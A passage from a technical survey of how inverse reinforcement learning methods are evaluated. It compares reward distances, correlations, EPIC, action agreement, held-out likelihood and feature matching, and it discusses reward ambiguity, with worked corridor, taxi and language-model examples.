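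This distance has no invariances. In the three-cell corridor, with equal weight on each of the nine state-action pairs, the true reward times ten has a root-mean-square error of 5.2, while the all-zero reward has an error of 0.58. By this measure, the all-zero reward is nine times closer to the truth, even though it gives the robot no reason to move and the scaled reward produces perfect behaviour.

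Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's algorithm in a 2007 experiment on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They measured reward loss, the $\ell_2$ distance between the true and learned rewards across all states, and policy loss, the total value lost over all states. The Bayesian method had lower loss on both.

They also prove that a Bayesian learner can meet both goals with a single reward estimate. The average of all plausible rewards, weighted by probability, minimises the expected squared error in the reward, and the optimal policy for that average minimises the expected policy loss. This holds only in expectation, and only if the learner's assumptions about the expert are right. For any two particular rewards, the two losses can still disagree, as they do in the corridor.

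The reward loss adds up over states, so it grows with the size of the MDP. If each state's true reward has variance 1, guessing zero everywhere gives a loss of about 3 with 10 states and about 32 with 1,000. The two algorithms also set the scale of the reward differently. The Bayesian method assumed that all rewards within a fixed range were equally likely beforehand, whereas Ng and Russell's algorithm, as Ramachandran and Amir show, amounts to assuming that most rewards are close to zero. Some of the gap in reward loss could therefore come from scale alone, but the gap in policy loss could not, because rescaling the reward doesn't affect the optimal policy.

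### What a distance means when the scale is arbitrary

An optimal expert's behaviour doesn't determine the scale of its reward, so a distance of 0.5 between the learned and true rewards is meaningless until someone chooses a unit. If the expert is soft-optimal, its entropy weight $\alpha$ provides one. Hao and colleagues set the expert's $\alpha$ to 1 and measure all rewards relative to it. An error of 0.5 in the reward gap between two one-off options then makes the predicted odds of choosing one over the other wrong by a factor of about 1.65.

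Fixing the reward's unit still leaves its shaping undetermined. Hao and colleagues report squared reward errors for their sepsis simulator using rewards that follow a particular anchor convention, and a different convention would give different errors. In the corridor, rewriting the true reward so that "stay" is worth 0 in every cell moves it a root-mean-square distance of 4.5 from the original, although both versions represent the same preferences under the normal controls. Before reporting a distance, an experimenter should convert the true reward to the same convention as the learned one.

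### Correlation of rewards

Many papers report a correlation instead, which avoids the problem of units. Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the two rewards by the product of their standard deviations:

$$\rho(R,\hat R)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathcal D}(R,\hat R)}{\sigma_{\mathcal D}(R)\,\sigma_{\mathcal D}(\hat R)}.$$

Adding a constant to the learned reward doesn't change its Pearson correlation with the true reward, because the covariance and standard deviations stay the same. Multiplying the learned reward by ten doesn't change the correlation either, because it multiplies both the covariance in the numerator and the product of standard deviations in the denominator by ten. Shaping can change the correlation because it adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which varies from one transition to the next and so changes the rewards relative to one another. Spearman's rank correlation applies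 the same formula to the rewards' ranks. It is also unaffected by scale and shift, and shaping can change it too.

| Learned reward in the corridor | Root-mean-square error | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Value lost from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward times 10 | 5.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True reward shaped with potentials 0, 10, 20 | 6.45 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| True reward plus 0.85 for ending in A | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0 |
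| True reward plus 0.95 for ending in A | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 9 |

Both correlations fix the problem in the first row but rate the harmless shaped reward below the one that keeps the robot in A forever. In addition, rank correlation ignores the size of rewards. A bonus for ending in A scores 0.87 whether it is 0.01 or 0.99, because the order of the rewards is the same, but the size of the bonus determines whether waiting in A is better than walking to the charger. The all-zero reward has no variance, so neither correlation is defined for it, which is at least better than giving it a good score.

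Chen and colleagues report both correlations for nine methods on six tasks. Their own method, LFIRL, averages 0.77 on Pearson correlation and 0.85 on rank correlation, compared with 0.66 and 0.74 for AIRL. The two measures sometimes give quite different results. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the competing methods DIFO and CLARE both score 0.79 on rank correlation, but on Pearson correlation DIFO scores 0.83 and CLARE scores 0.51. CLARE seems to order the rewards about as well as DIFO but to get their sizes much more wrong.

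These correlations are between raw rewards, so shaping affects them. LFIRL chooses an offset for each state's value, favoring offsets that keep the resulting rewards small. Changing these offsets amounts to potential shaping. Part of LFIRL's lead might therefore come from choosing shaping that happens to resemble the benchmark's true rewards, rather than from capturing the expert's preferences better. Correlating the rewards after removing shaping would help separate the two explanations.

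### Correlation of returns

An agent maximises its return, so another option is to correlate the returns that the two rewards give to the same trajectories. Earlier papers had drawn scatter plots of one return against the other, and Gleave and colleagues turned these plots into a distance:

$$D_{\text{return}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(G_R(\xi),\,G_{\hat R}(\xi)\big)}{2}},$$

where $\xi$ is a random trajectory and $G_R(\xi)$ is its return under reward $R$. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a correlation of −1.

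If every trajectory starts in the same state and never ends, shaping changes every return by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, which leaves the correlation unchanged. With random start states, the amount differs between trajectories. In the corridor, the best trajectories from A, B and C have true returns of 9, 10 and 10. Under the reward shaped with potentials of 0, 10 and 20, their returns are 9, 0 and −10. The correlation across these three trajectories is −0.85, even though the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

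Potential shaping can make the correlation between the two rewards' returns misleadingly high or low. If both rewards include a very large potential at one of the start states, nearly all the variation in both returns comes from where the agent started, so the correlation is close to 1 however different the behavior they favor. If the potential is large and positive in one reward and large and negative in the other, the correlation is close to −1.

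Gleave and colleagues found this failure in PointMass, a task where the agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. One reward is 1 whenever the agent is within 0.05 of the origin. Another adds a shaping term that depends on how the agent's distance from the origin changes. The two rewards are equivalent, but their return distance is 0.56 because the start position is random. That distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. An experimenter could avoid the problem by correlating only trajectories that share a start state, if the environment allows repeated starts from one state.

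A similar issue arises with language models, where a reward model usually gives one score to a whole response. The score works like a return, and the prompt like a start state. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the rewards behind fine-tuned models and compared them with five known reward models. Their training method only compares responses to the same prompt, so it cannot determine a constant added to all the scores for one prompt. Such constants would still affect a correlation pooled across prompts.

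The reported agreement is still high, with Pearson correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 and rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. The reconstructed and known rewards also agreed on which of two responses was better in 84–88% of comparisons. A correlation over all responses can miss disagreements among the highest-scoring ones, so Beigi and colleagues also compared the top 10% of responses under each reward and found that the two groups overlapped by 89–93%. For two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9, the overlap would be only about 70%. The reconstruction therefore seems more accurate among the best responses than its overall correlation suggests, at least for the kinds of response in the test set.

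### Heat maps

Papers on gridworlds often show the true and learned rewards side by side as coloured grids and leave the comparison to the reader. This can help readers find obvious mistakes, such as a reward in the wrong corner. But the grids show raw rewards, including any shaping, so two rewards that differ only by shaping can look different.

Gleave and colleagues draw two pairs of rewards as heat maps of a 3 by 3 grid, with a coloured wedge in each cell for every possible move. The first pair, Sparse and Dense, look very different, but Dense is only a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse. The maps also show the optimal actions in bold, which helps with this pair but not with the second, Path and Cliff. The best policies for Path and Cliff differ only when moves can slip, and the maps mark the best actions for moves that always succeed, so the bold actions are the same for both. Heat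 maps are also impractical for robots with many joints, where there is no grid to colour.

### Removing the shaping first

One solution is to search all the rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other. Gleave and colleagues tried this as a baseline. The search must hold one of the two rewards fixed, because otherwise it can shrink both towards zero and make any two rewards look identical. The search was slow and inaccurate. The PointMass comparisons took 31 hours, and the search gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.58.

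Their preferred measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the shaping with a formula and then correlates what is left. It replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$, but it lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. A similar cancellation removes the potential of $s'$. EPIC then applies the same distance as before, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, to the converted rewards. It gives less than 0.001 for the equivalent PointMass rewards, 0 for Sparse and Dense, and 0.27 for Path and Cliff. In the corridor, it gives 0 for the rescaled and shaped rewards, and 0.44 and 0.48 for bonuses of 0.85 and 0.95 in A. The formula averages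 over transitions that may be impossible, such as a jump from A to C. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing it exactly requires access to all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments, so larger tasks rely on samples.

### The answer depends on the data

These scores all average over a coverage distribution, so errors where that distribution puts no weight don't affect them. Suppose an experimenter compares rewards only along the expert's route from A to the charger. The reward that adds 0.95 for ending in A equals the true reward on every step of that route, because the expert never makes a move that ends in A. Its distance from the true reward is zero by every measure described so far, but a robot that plans with it loses its entire return.

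Gleave and colleagues built their Mirage reward, which is wrong only near one spot behind the wall in PointMaze, to exploit this. They measured EPIC distances from the true reward using data from a policy that acts at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two:

| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
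| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

With random data, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. With expert data, its distance from the true reward is zero, within sampling error. With the mixture, it is about as far from the true reward as the state-only AIRL reward is. New policies trained on either Mirage or the state-only AIRL reward did badly in the maze, so the result with the mixture is the right one.

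The mixture works because the expert's actions take the agent round the wall and the random actions then make it stray from the goal. Pooling the random and expert data would probably not have worked, since neither policy reaches the relevant spot often. An experimenter who doesn't already know where the error is can only aim for broad coverage of plausible transitions. Covering every transition isn't ideal either, because it gives weight to impossible ones, such as teleporting through the wall.

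For the four learned rewards, EPIC gives the same ranking with all three sets of data, and each distance changes by less than a factor of two. Return correlation is less stable. With random data, it puts the state-only AIRL reward 22 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward, but with expert data only about 1.5 times as far. The nearest-version search is even less stable, with corresponding ratios of 96 and 2. EPIC's stability here is reassuring, but Mirage shows that it has limits.

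Tran and colleagues show how the results depend on coverage by reporting two correlations for each method, one for states that an agent visited in its own demonstrations and one for states that only other agents visited. They first convert the true rewards to the same anchor convention as the learned ones. In their driving task, with 100 recorded decisions per agent, two methods that learn from each agent separately had correlations of about −0.11 in states that only other agents visited, while their pooled method reached 0.88. With 500 decisions, the separate methods rose to 0.79 and 0.68, and the pooled method to 0.91. A single correlation over all states would have hidden most of these differences. Neither correlation covers states that no agent visited.

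Poor coverage is also a problem when a reward distance is the training objective. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards. For simulated robot-arm tasks, they minimised the squared error between predicted and known rewards on sampled states, which makes sense because the known rewards fix both the scale and the shaping. When the samples missed regions that a policy might explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit. The researchers suggest collecting more reward labels in the states that policies visit during training.

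A small distance from the true reward on successful behaviour may also be a poor guide to which reward trains the best policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a reward as computer code, trains policies on it and revises it. It measured EPIC distances from the benchmark's own reward, using transitions from a competent policy. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 for the written rewards, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But distance hardly predicted how well the resulting policies did, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four other control tasks.

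Narrow coverage could explain this result, since a policy early in training visits many states that a competent one avoids. The result may also arise because the robot-arm benchmark measures successes rather than reward, and a policy trained on a reward quite unlike the benchmark's can still succeed. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Sorting good trajectories from bad

Some recent papers use a less demanding test and check only whether the learned reward scores good behaviour higher than bad. Chen and colleagues did this for Push-T and for a pen-turning task with a robot hand. They collected equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality trajectories, scored them with each learned reward, and reported the share that the reward classified correctly, which would be 50% for guessing.

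Offline ML-IRL, which learns from a fixed dataset, scored 66% at sorting whole trajectories on the pen task and 43% on Push-T. The Push-T score was worse than chance even though the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.45 with the true rewards for individual state-action pairs. One possible reason is that small errors in the same direction add up over many steps.

Passing the test is weak evidence, because the result depends on which bad trajectories the experimenter includes. For example, the corridor reward that adds 0.95 for ending in A gives a return of 9 to walking to the charger and 4.5 to stepping back and forth between A and B, so it ranks them correctly. It fails only if the test includes a trajectory where the robot waits in A, which gets 9.5. Bad trajectories from clumsy or half-trained policies may not include the behaviour that a policy would discover by optimising the learned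 reward.

Experimenters with human data have no true reward to compare against, but they can compare learned rewards with each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) learned a reward for each of about 50 participants in a pedestrian task and in a highway task, using both a new method and standard AIRL. Rewards from different training runs of the same method had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.88, and rewards from the two methods agreed about as well. This is good evidence that the result is stable but weaker evidence that it is right, because the two methods are closely related and learned from the same data, so they could easily share a mistake.

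Gleave and colleagues suggest a more ambitious substitute for benchmarks: learning a proxy reward once from a large human dataset and measuring other rewards against it. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.10 from the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true one. But showing that the proxy is within 0.05 still requires some access to the true reward.

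Trajectory sorting is more useful for rejecting rewards than for approving them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes CARD, a system that uses it this way. Before training a policy on a new reward, CARD checks whether the reward scores stored successful trajectories above failed ones, and skips the training if it doesn't.

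## Checking the reward against the expert's own actions

The true reward of a taxi driver or a foraging bird is unknown, so researchers who study them can only score a learned reward against recorded behaviour. To do this, they compute a policy from the learned reward, which requires either the environment's dynamics or a simulator. They can then count how many of the expert's actions the policy reproduces, compute how probable it makes new demonstrations, or compare how much of each feature, such as collisions or miles of motorway, the expert and the policy accumulate.

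### Counting matching actions

Action agreement is the share of the expert's recorded actions that the optimal policy for the learned reward, $\hat\pi$, would also have taken:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(s_i)=a_i\right],$$

where $(s_i,a_i)$ are the $N$ demonstrated state-action pairs. Arora and Doshi call this measure learned behaviour accuracy.

A policy can score almost perfectly and still fail at the task. If the robot in the 20-cell corridor chooses the wrong action only in its starting cell, it never leaves that cell, but it still matches 99 of the actions in a 100-step demonstration. The score covers only the robot's choices in states the expert reached, so a mistake that keeps the robot from reaching the later states counts only once.

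Agreement can also be low when a policy is as good as the expert's. Suppose an expert crosses an open 10 by 10 grid from the bottom-left corner to a goal in the top-right, alternating between right and up. The trip takes 18 moves, and for the first 17 of them right and up are equally good. A policy that always picks the direction the expert didn't take on those 17 moves matches only the last one, for an agreement of 6%, but it reaches the goal just as quickly.

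In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) measured the share of states in which the learned policy and the expert chose different actions when steering a simulated sailing boat. The true reward had a weight of −100,000 on sailing straight into the wind and weights between −1 and −4 on the other directions. A policy that differs from the expert only by sailing straight into the wind in one state gets the same score as one that differs only by taking a slightly slower course in one state.

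For their gridworlds they used a finer measure,

$$J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_E(s)\left(\hat\pi(a|s)-\pi_E(a|s)\right)^2,$$

where $d_E(s)$ is the share of time the expert spends in state $s$. It compares action probabilities, so it can handle an expert who sometimes acts at random. It still takes no account of what a wrong action costs.

Randomness in the expert's choices also limits how high action agreement can go. If a soft-optimal expert picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, even the optimal policy for the true reward matches only 73% of the expert's actions. With human data nobody knows this limit, so 70% agreement could be excellent or mediocre.

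### The probability of new demonstrations

Held-out likelihood uses the whole distribution over actions. The researcher keeps $n$ demonstrations out of training and computes their average log probability under the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward:

$$\ell(\hat R)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log\pi_{\hat R}\left(a_t^i\,|\,s_t^i\right).$$

Values closer to zero are better. This measure requires an assumption about how the expert's choices vary, including the value of $\alpha$. For a single choice between actions worth 1 and 0, with $\alpha=1$, it gives quite different results from action agreement:

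| Learned reward | Expected action agreement | Expected log probability |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 73% | −0.58 |
| True reward times ten | 73% | −2.69 |
| Zero for both actions | 50% (random ties) | −0.69 |

Multiplying the true reward by ten gives the worse action a probability of about 1 in 22,000, but the expert takes that action 27% of the time. This overconfidence greatly lowers the likelihood but does not affect agreement.

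Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain what the score measures. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under any policy, so they cancel when we compare the expert's policy with the learned one. The amount by which the expected log probability falls short of the best possible is therefore the KL divergence between the two distributions over trajectories. Multiplied by $\alpha$, this shortfall is also a kind of regret:

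$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\pi_E}\,\|\,P_{\pi_{\hat R}}\right)=V_{\text{soft}}^{\pi_{\hat R}}(\hat R)-V_{\text{soft}}^{\pi_E}(\hat R).$$

The right-hand side is the value the *expert* gives up under the *learned* reward, whereas entropy-regularised regret is the value the learned policy gives up under the true reward. Researchers can therefore estimate likelihood without the true reward, but a good likelihood doesn't directly measure how much true reward a robot would earn.

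The score also depends on the model of behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. The paper's MaxEnt model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses at each junction according to ordinary optimal Q-values gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. Both models use the same reward, so a poor likelihood may come from the model of behaviour rather than the reward.

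### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested MaxEnt on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP whose states were over 300,000 road segments. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After removing trips that were too short, noisy or circular, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

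Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination. "Distance matched" below is the average share of the route that the prediction got right, and "close matches" is the share of trips where the prediction got at least 90% of the route right.

| Model | Distance matched | Close matches | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
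| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Junction-by-junction choice | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Same weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. But assuming that drivers take the fastest route already matches 72% of the distance they drove, so the learned reward adds only 6 points. Without that baseline, MaxEnt's 79% would look far more impressive. The figure is also easy to misread as a share of trips. Rawat and Rust say the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but it came close to the actual route on 53% of trips.

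The gap in log probability looks larger. A difference of 1.06 means that MaxEnt typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the junction-by-junction model did. The paper's text attributes this number to training trips and the table's caption to withheld trips, but with only 22 weights and roughly 1,850 training trips, the discrepancy probably matters little. It could matter more that Ziebart and colleagues, to save time, trained MaxEnt on a limited class of reasonably good routes. If they also computed its probabilities within that class, part of its lead comes from having fewer alternatives to spread probability over.

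### New trips and new environments

Testing on held-out demonstrations guards against overfitting, but it can't separate two rewards that predict the same behaviour. Any new demonstration from the same environment has the same probability under both rewards, so collecting more doesn't help. The extreme case is the log-policy reward from earlier, $\hat R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_E(a|s)$.

Demonstrations in a different environment can expose this reward. Its soft value is zero in every state, because

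$$\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{\alpha\log\pi_E(a|s)+\gamma\cdot 0}{\alpha}\right)=\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_E(a|s)=0.$$

The dynamics affect this calculation only through the value of the next state, which is always zero. Under this reward, the expert would therefore take the same actions with the same probabilities however the environment's dynamics changed.

In the three-cell corridor with $\alpha=1$, a soft-optimal expert in cell B presses "right", towards the charger, 77% of the time. The true reward and the log-policy reward both give the expert's choices there an average log probability of −0.67. If someone reverses the controls, the expert presses "left" 77% of the time instead. The true reward predicts this and still scores −0.67, but the log-policy reward scores −2.52, much worse than the −1.10 from guessing at random.

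The taxi test includes a mild version of this check. Each destination creates a slightly different MDP, and all of them share one set of weights, so a table of the turns drivers make on the way to the airport would be useless for predicting trips to the stadium. A stronger check comes from economics. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model of preferences from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

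This test assumes that the expert has adapted to the new environment. Just after the controls are reversed, a person will probably keep pressing the old buttons from habit, and the log-policy reward will seem to explain the person's actions better. The candidate rewards must also predict different actions in the new environment.

### Matching feature counts

Feature matching ignores individual actions and compares totals. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. Researchers estimate the expert's expected discounted feature totals from $m$ demonstrations,

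$$\hat\mu_E=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi\left(s_t^i\right),$$

and score the learned policy by the distance $\|\mu(\hat\pi)-\hat\mu_E\|_2$. This requires the right features and a way to run the policy. If the features depend only on the state, it doesn't even require a record of the expert's actions.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this distance limits the loss in value. The value of a policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so if $\|w\|_2\le 1$ and the feature totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's true totals,

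$$\left|w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\right|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\hat\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

The argument holds for every allowed $w$, so it doesn't require knowing the true weights. Few tests that don't use the true reward give a guarantee this strong.

The test reveals little about the reward because the learned weights do not appear in the inequality. They affect the score only through the policy $\hat\pi$, so any weights that produce the same policy get the same score. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

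Their driving experiment illustrates this. One of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm tried to imitate each one. There was no true reward, so they compared feature totals. They also chose the final policies by inspection, which probably helped the match. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars:

| Feature | Driver | Learned policy | Learned weight |
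|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Off-road, left | 0 | 0 | −0.011 |
| Left lane | 0 | 0 | −0.277 |
| Middle lane | 1 | 1 | 0.813 |
| Right lane | 0 | 0 | −0.510 |
| Off-road, right | 0 | 0 | −0.015 |

The totals match almost perfectly. But as preferences, these weights imply that driving in the right lane is over 30 times as bad as driving off the road beside it, and that collisions are slightly good. The driver never left the middle lane, so the demonstration didn't show whether driving in the right lane or off the road was worse. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a car using these weights might well drive off the road.

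Even the guarantee about the policy depends on the choice of features. A driver who changes lanes every second and one who changes once a minute can both spend half their time in each lane. If the features record only lane position, the two drivers' feature averages are the same, although a passenger would strongly prefer the second driver. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the possible loss grows with the largest error in the linear approximation.

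Neu and Szepesvári point out that the guarantee also assumes the features are scaled correctly. If a distance is in kilometres instead of metres, its weight has to be 1,000 times larger to express the same preference, and so does the bound. In their gridworlds, they mixed the features linearly, which kept the true reward a weighted sum of the features. The average policy error $J$ of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while the error of their own natural-gradient method stayed close to zero. The comparison favours their method because it directly minimises an estimate of $J$.

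The guarantee can also require a lot of data. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid with 64 features and $\gamma=0.99$. Their theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence of losing at most a tenth of the largest possible value. In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the expert's performance.

MaxEnt training stops when the model's feature totals equal the expert's, because the gradient of its log-likelihood is the difference between the two. A good match on the training demonstrations therefore shows only that the optimisation converged. The totals have to come from new demonstrations to count as evidence about the reward.

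### Rewards inferred from a language model's outputs

Researchers now apply the same checks to language models. Beigi and colleagues reconstruct the reward behind a fine-tuned model by training a network to pick out that model's response from a set of five, where the other four come from the model before fine-tuning. With perfect training, the reward of a response is the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the two models, plus a constant for each prompt. This is close to the log-policy reward, so training the same original model on it with the same settings should reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour almost by construction.

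Besides comparing true rewards, the evaluation had GPT-4 choose between responses from the fine-tuned model and from a model retrained on the reconstructed reward. Across five reward models, the retrained models won 45.8–49.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. For four of the five, the 95% interval includes 50%. But a judge can find two models equally good even if they behave differently. In a comparison of methods, retraining recovered 94% of the gain in true reward, but the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model fell only from 0.046 for the original model to 0.024 after retraining.

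The same comparison included direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the fine-tuned model's responses without learning a separate reward. It did slightly better on every measure, with a KL divergence of 0.018 and a win rate of 49.6%, so matching behaviour is no reason to prefer the method that learns a reward. Beigi and colleagues want a separate reward so that they can find which features of a response increase it, and they acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy. Their results support the claim that the reconstructed reward can explain the change from one particular model to another, but don't establish that the fine-tuned model would pursue the same reward in situations unlike those in the data.

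*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses this ambiguity more directly. It infers a probability distribution over rewards from a language model's outputs, narrows it with successive rounds of evidence, and looks for signs that an inferred objective relies on shortcuts. It then tests the refined reward by training a policy with it. Success in this test supports using the reward for training. The width of the distribution indicates how many other explanations of the outputs remain.

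## How to score an answer when many rewards fit

Suppose two algorithms are given the same recordings of the corridor robot, and one returns the true reward while the other returns a constant. Both rewards make the recorded behaviour optimal, so both fit the recordings equally well. A direct comparison with the true reward still gives the algorithms very different scores, because they pick differently among the rewards that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* notes that this choice can be accidental. A linear-programming solver that only has to satisfy the constraints may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule.

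Among the rewards that fit, that paper picks the one with the largest gap between the demonstrators' return and the return of a much worse baseline policy, such as choosing actions at random. This rule excludes constant rewards, but the score of the chosen reward still depends partly on the rule.

Researchers have tried four approaches when many rewards fit: agreeing on one representative reward, returning every reward that fits, grading how well any given reward fits, and returning a probability distribution over rewards.

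### Agreeing on one representative

For a soft-optimal expert with known dynamics, discount factor and $\alpha$, only shaping is left undetermined. Kang traces this theorem to work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in econometrics: two bounded rewards $R_1(s,a)$ and $R_2(s,a)$ produce the same policy if and only if some bounded function $\Phi$ satisfies

$$R_1(s,a)-R_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

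A convention therefore has to fix one number per state. Economists do so with an anchor action of known reward. In John Rust's classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the price of an engine is known. Setting the anchor's reward to zero and $\alpha$ to 1, Kang's proof doubles as a recipe:

1. For each action, take the log of its probability minus the log of the anchor's. This is the difference between their soft Q-values.
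2. Solve $v(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,\text{anchor}]-\log\pi(\text{anchor}\,|\,s)$, which is one linear equation per state and has a unique solution.
3. Compute $R(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a]$.

If the anchor's reward is not really zero, the recipe still returns a unique answer, and the theorem shows what that answer is. Let $W(s)$ be the true value of taking the anchor action forever, starting from $s$. The recipe returns

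$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')\,|\,s,a]-W(s).$$

This is a shaped version of the true reward, and it is zero for the anchor action, as the convention requires. It measures how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ once and then the anchor action forever, compared with taking the anchor action from the start.

In the corridor, the true reward for staying at the charger is 1, so with "stay" as the anchor, $W$ is 10 in C and 0 elsewhere. This is why the reward recovered earlier under that convention was 10 for stepping right from B and −10 for stepping left from C, instead of 1 and 0. An assumption that is off by 1 in a single cell has produced errors of up to 10. More demonstrations only narrow the confidence intervals around these wrong values. Held-out demonstrations from the same corridor can't reveal the mistake, because the recovered reward predicts them perfectly.

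Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That description is reasonable for behaviour in one environment, but the number 10 describes the robot's preferences only if staying at the charger is worth nothing to the robot.

A false anchor is harmless if its true reward is the same amount $c$ in every state, because the recovered reward is then $R-c$. In the bus example, forgetting a fixed fee for each engine replacement shifts every reward equally. If the forgotten cost depends on the bus's mileage, part of the error ends up in the estimated cost of keeping the old engine.

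An alternative is to choose the representative by optimisation. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses the shaping that minimises the reward's mean square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. In a repeated choice between rewards of 1 and 0, where the expert picks the better option 73% of the time, this rule returns 0.27 and −0.73. These rewards have the correct gap of 1, but their level is a convention.

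With this choice, the squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the estimated policy, up to a logarithmic factor, so the reconstruction does not magnify mistakes. For states with $d$ continuous dimensions and Q-values with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), the squared error falls like $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ in the number of observations $N$, ignoring logarithms. With $\beta=2$, halving the squared error takes 4 times the data in four dimensions and 64 times in twenty. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate when the shaping is fixed in advance. They say that their rule chooses a representative reward but does not remove the ambiguity. The error rates describe the distance to that representative, which may be far from the reward the expert had.

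Requiring the reward to depend only on the state instead excludes some rewards altogether. According to Kang, this requirement determines the reward up to an additive constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions $\Phi$ for which $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\,|\,s,a]$ is the same for every action.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can also make the answer very sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an optimal expert's action leads to state $s_+$ with probability slightly above one half, and otherwise to $s_-$. Say the probability is 51%, and the alternative action gives even odds. A state-only reward that fits must then be at least as high in $s_+$ as in $s_-$. If the learner estimates the probability as 49%, it will instead require the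 reward to be at least as high in $s_-$ as in $s_+$. A true reward of 1 for $s_+$ and −1 for $s_-$ is then at least 1 away from every reward the learner considers possible, however small the error in the dynamics. This doesn't happen if the reward can depend on the action, because a small bonus for the expert's action can make up for the error.

The same paper shows that another popular restriction, requiring the expert's actions to beat all others by a fixed margin, can rule out every reward after an equally small error.

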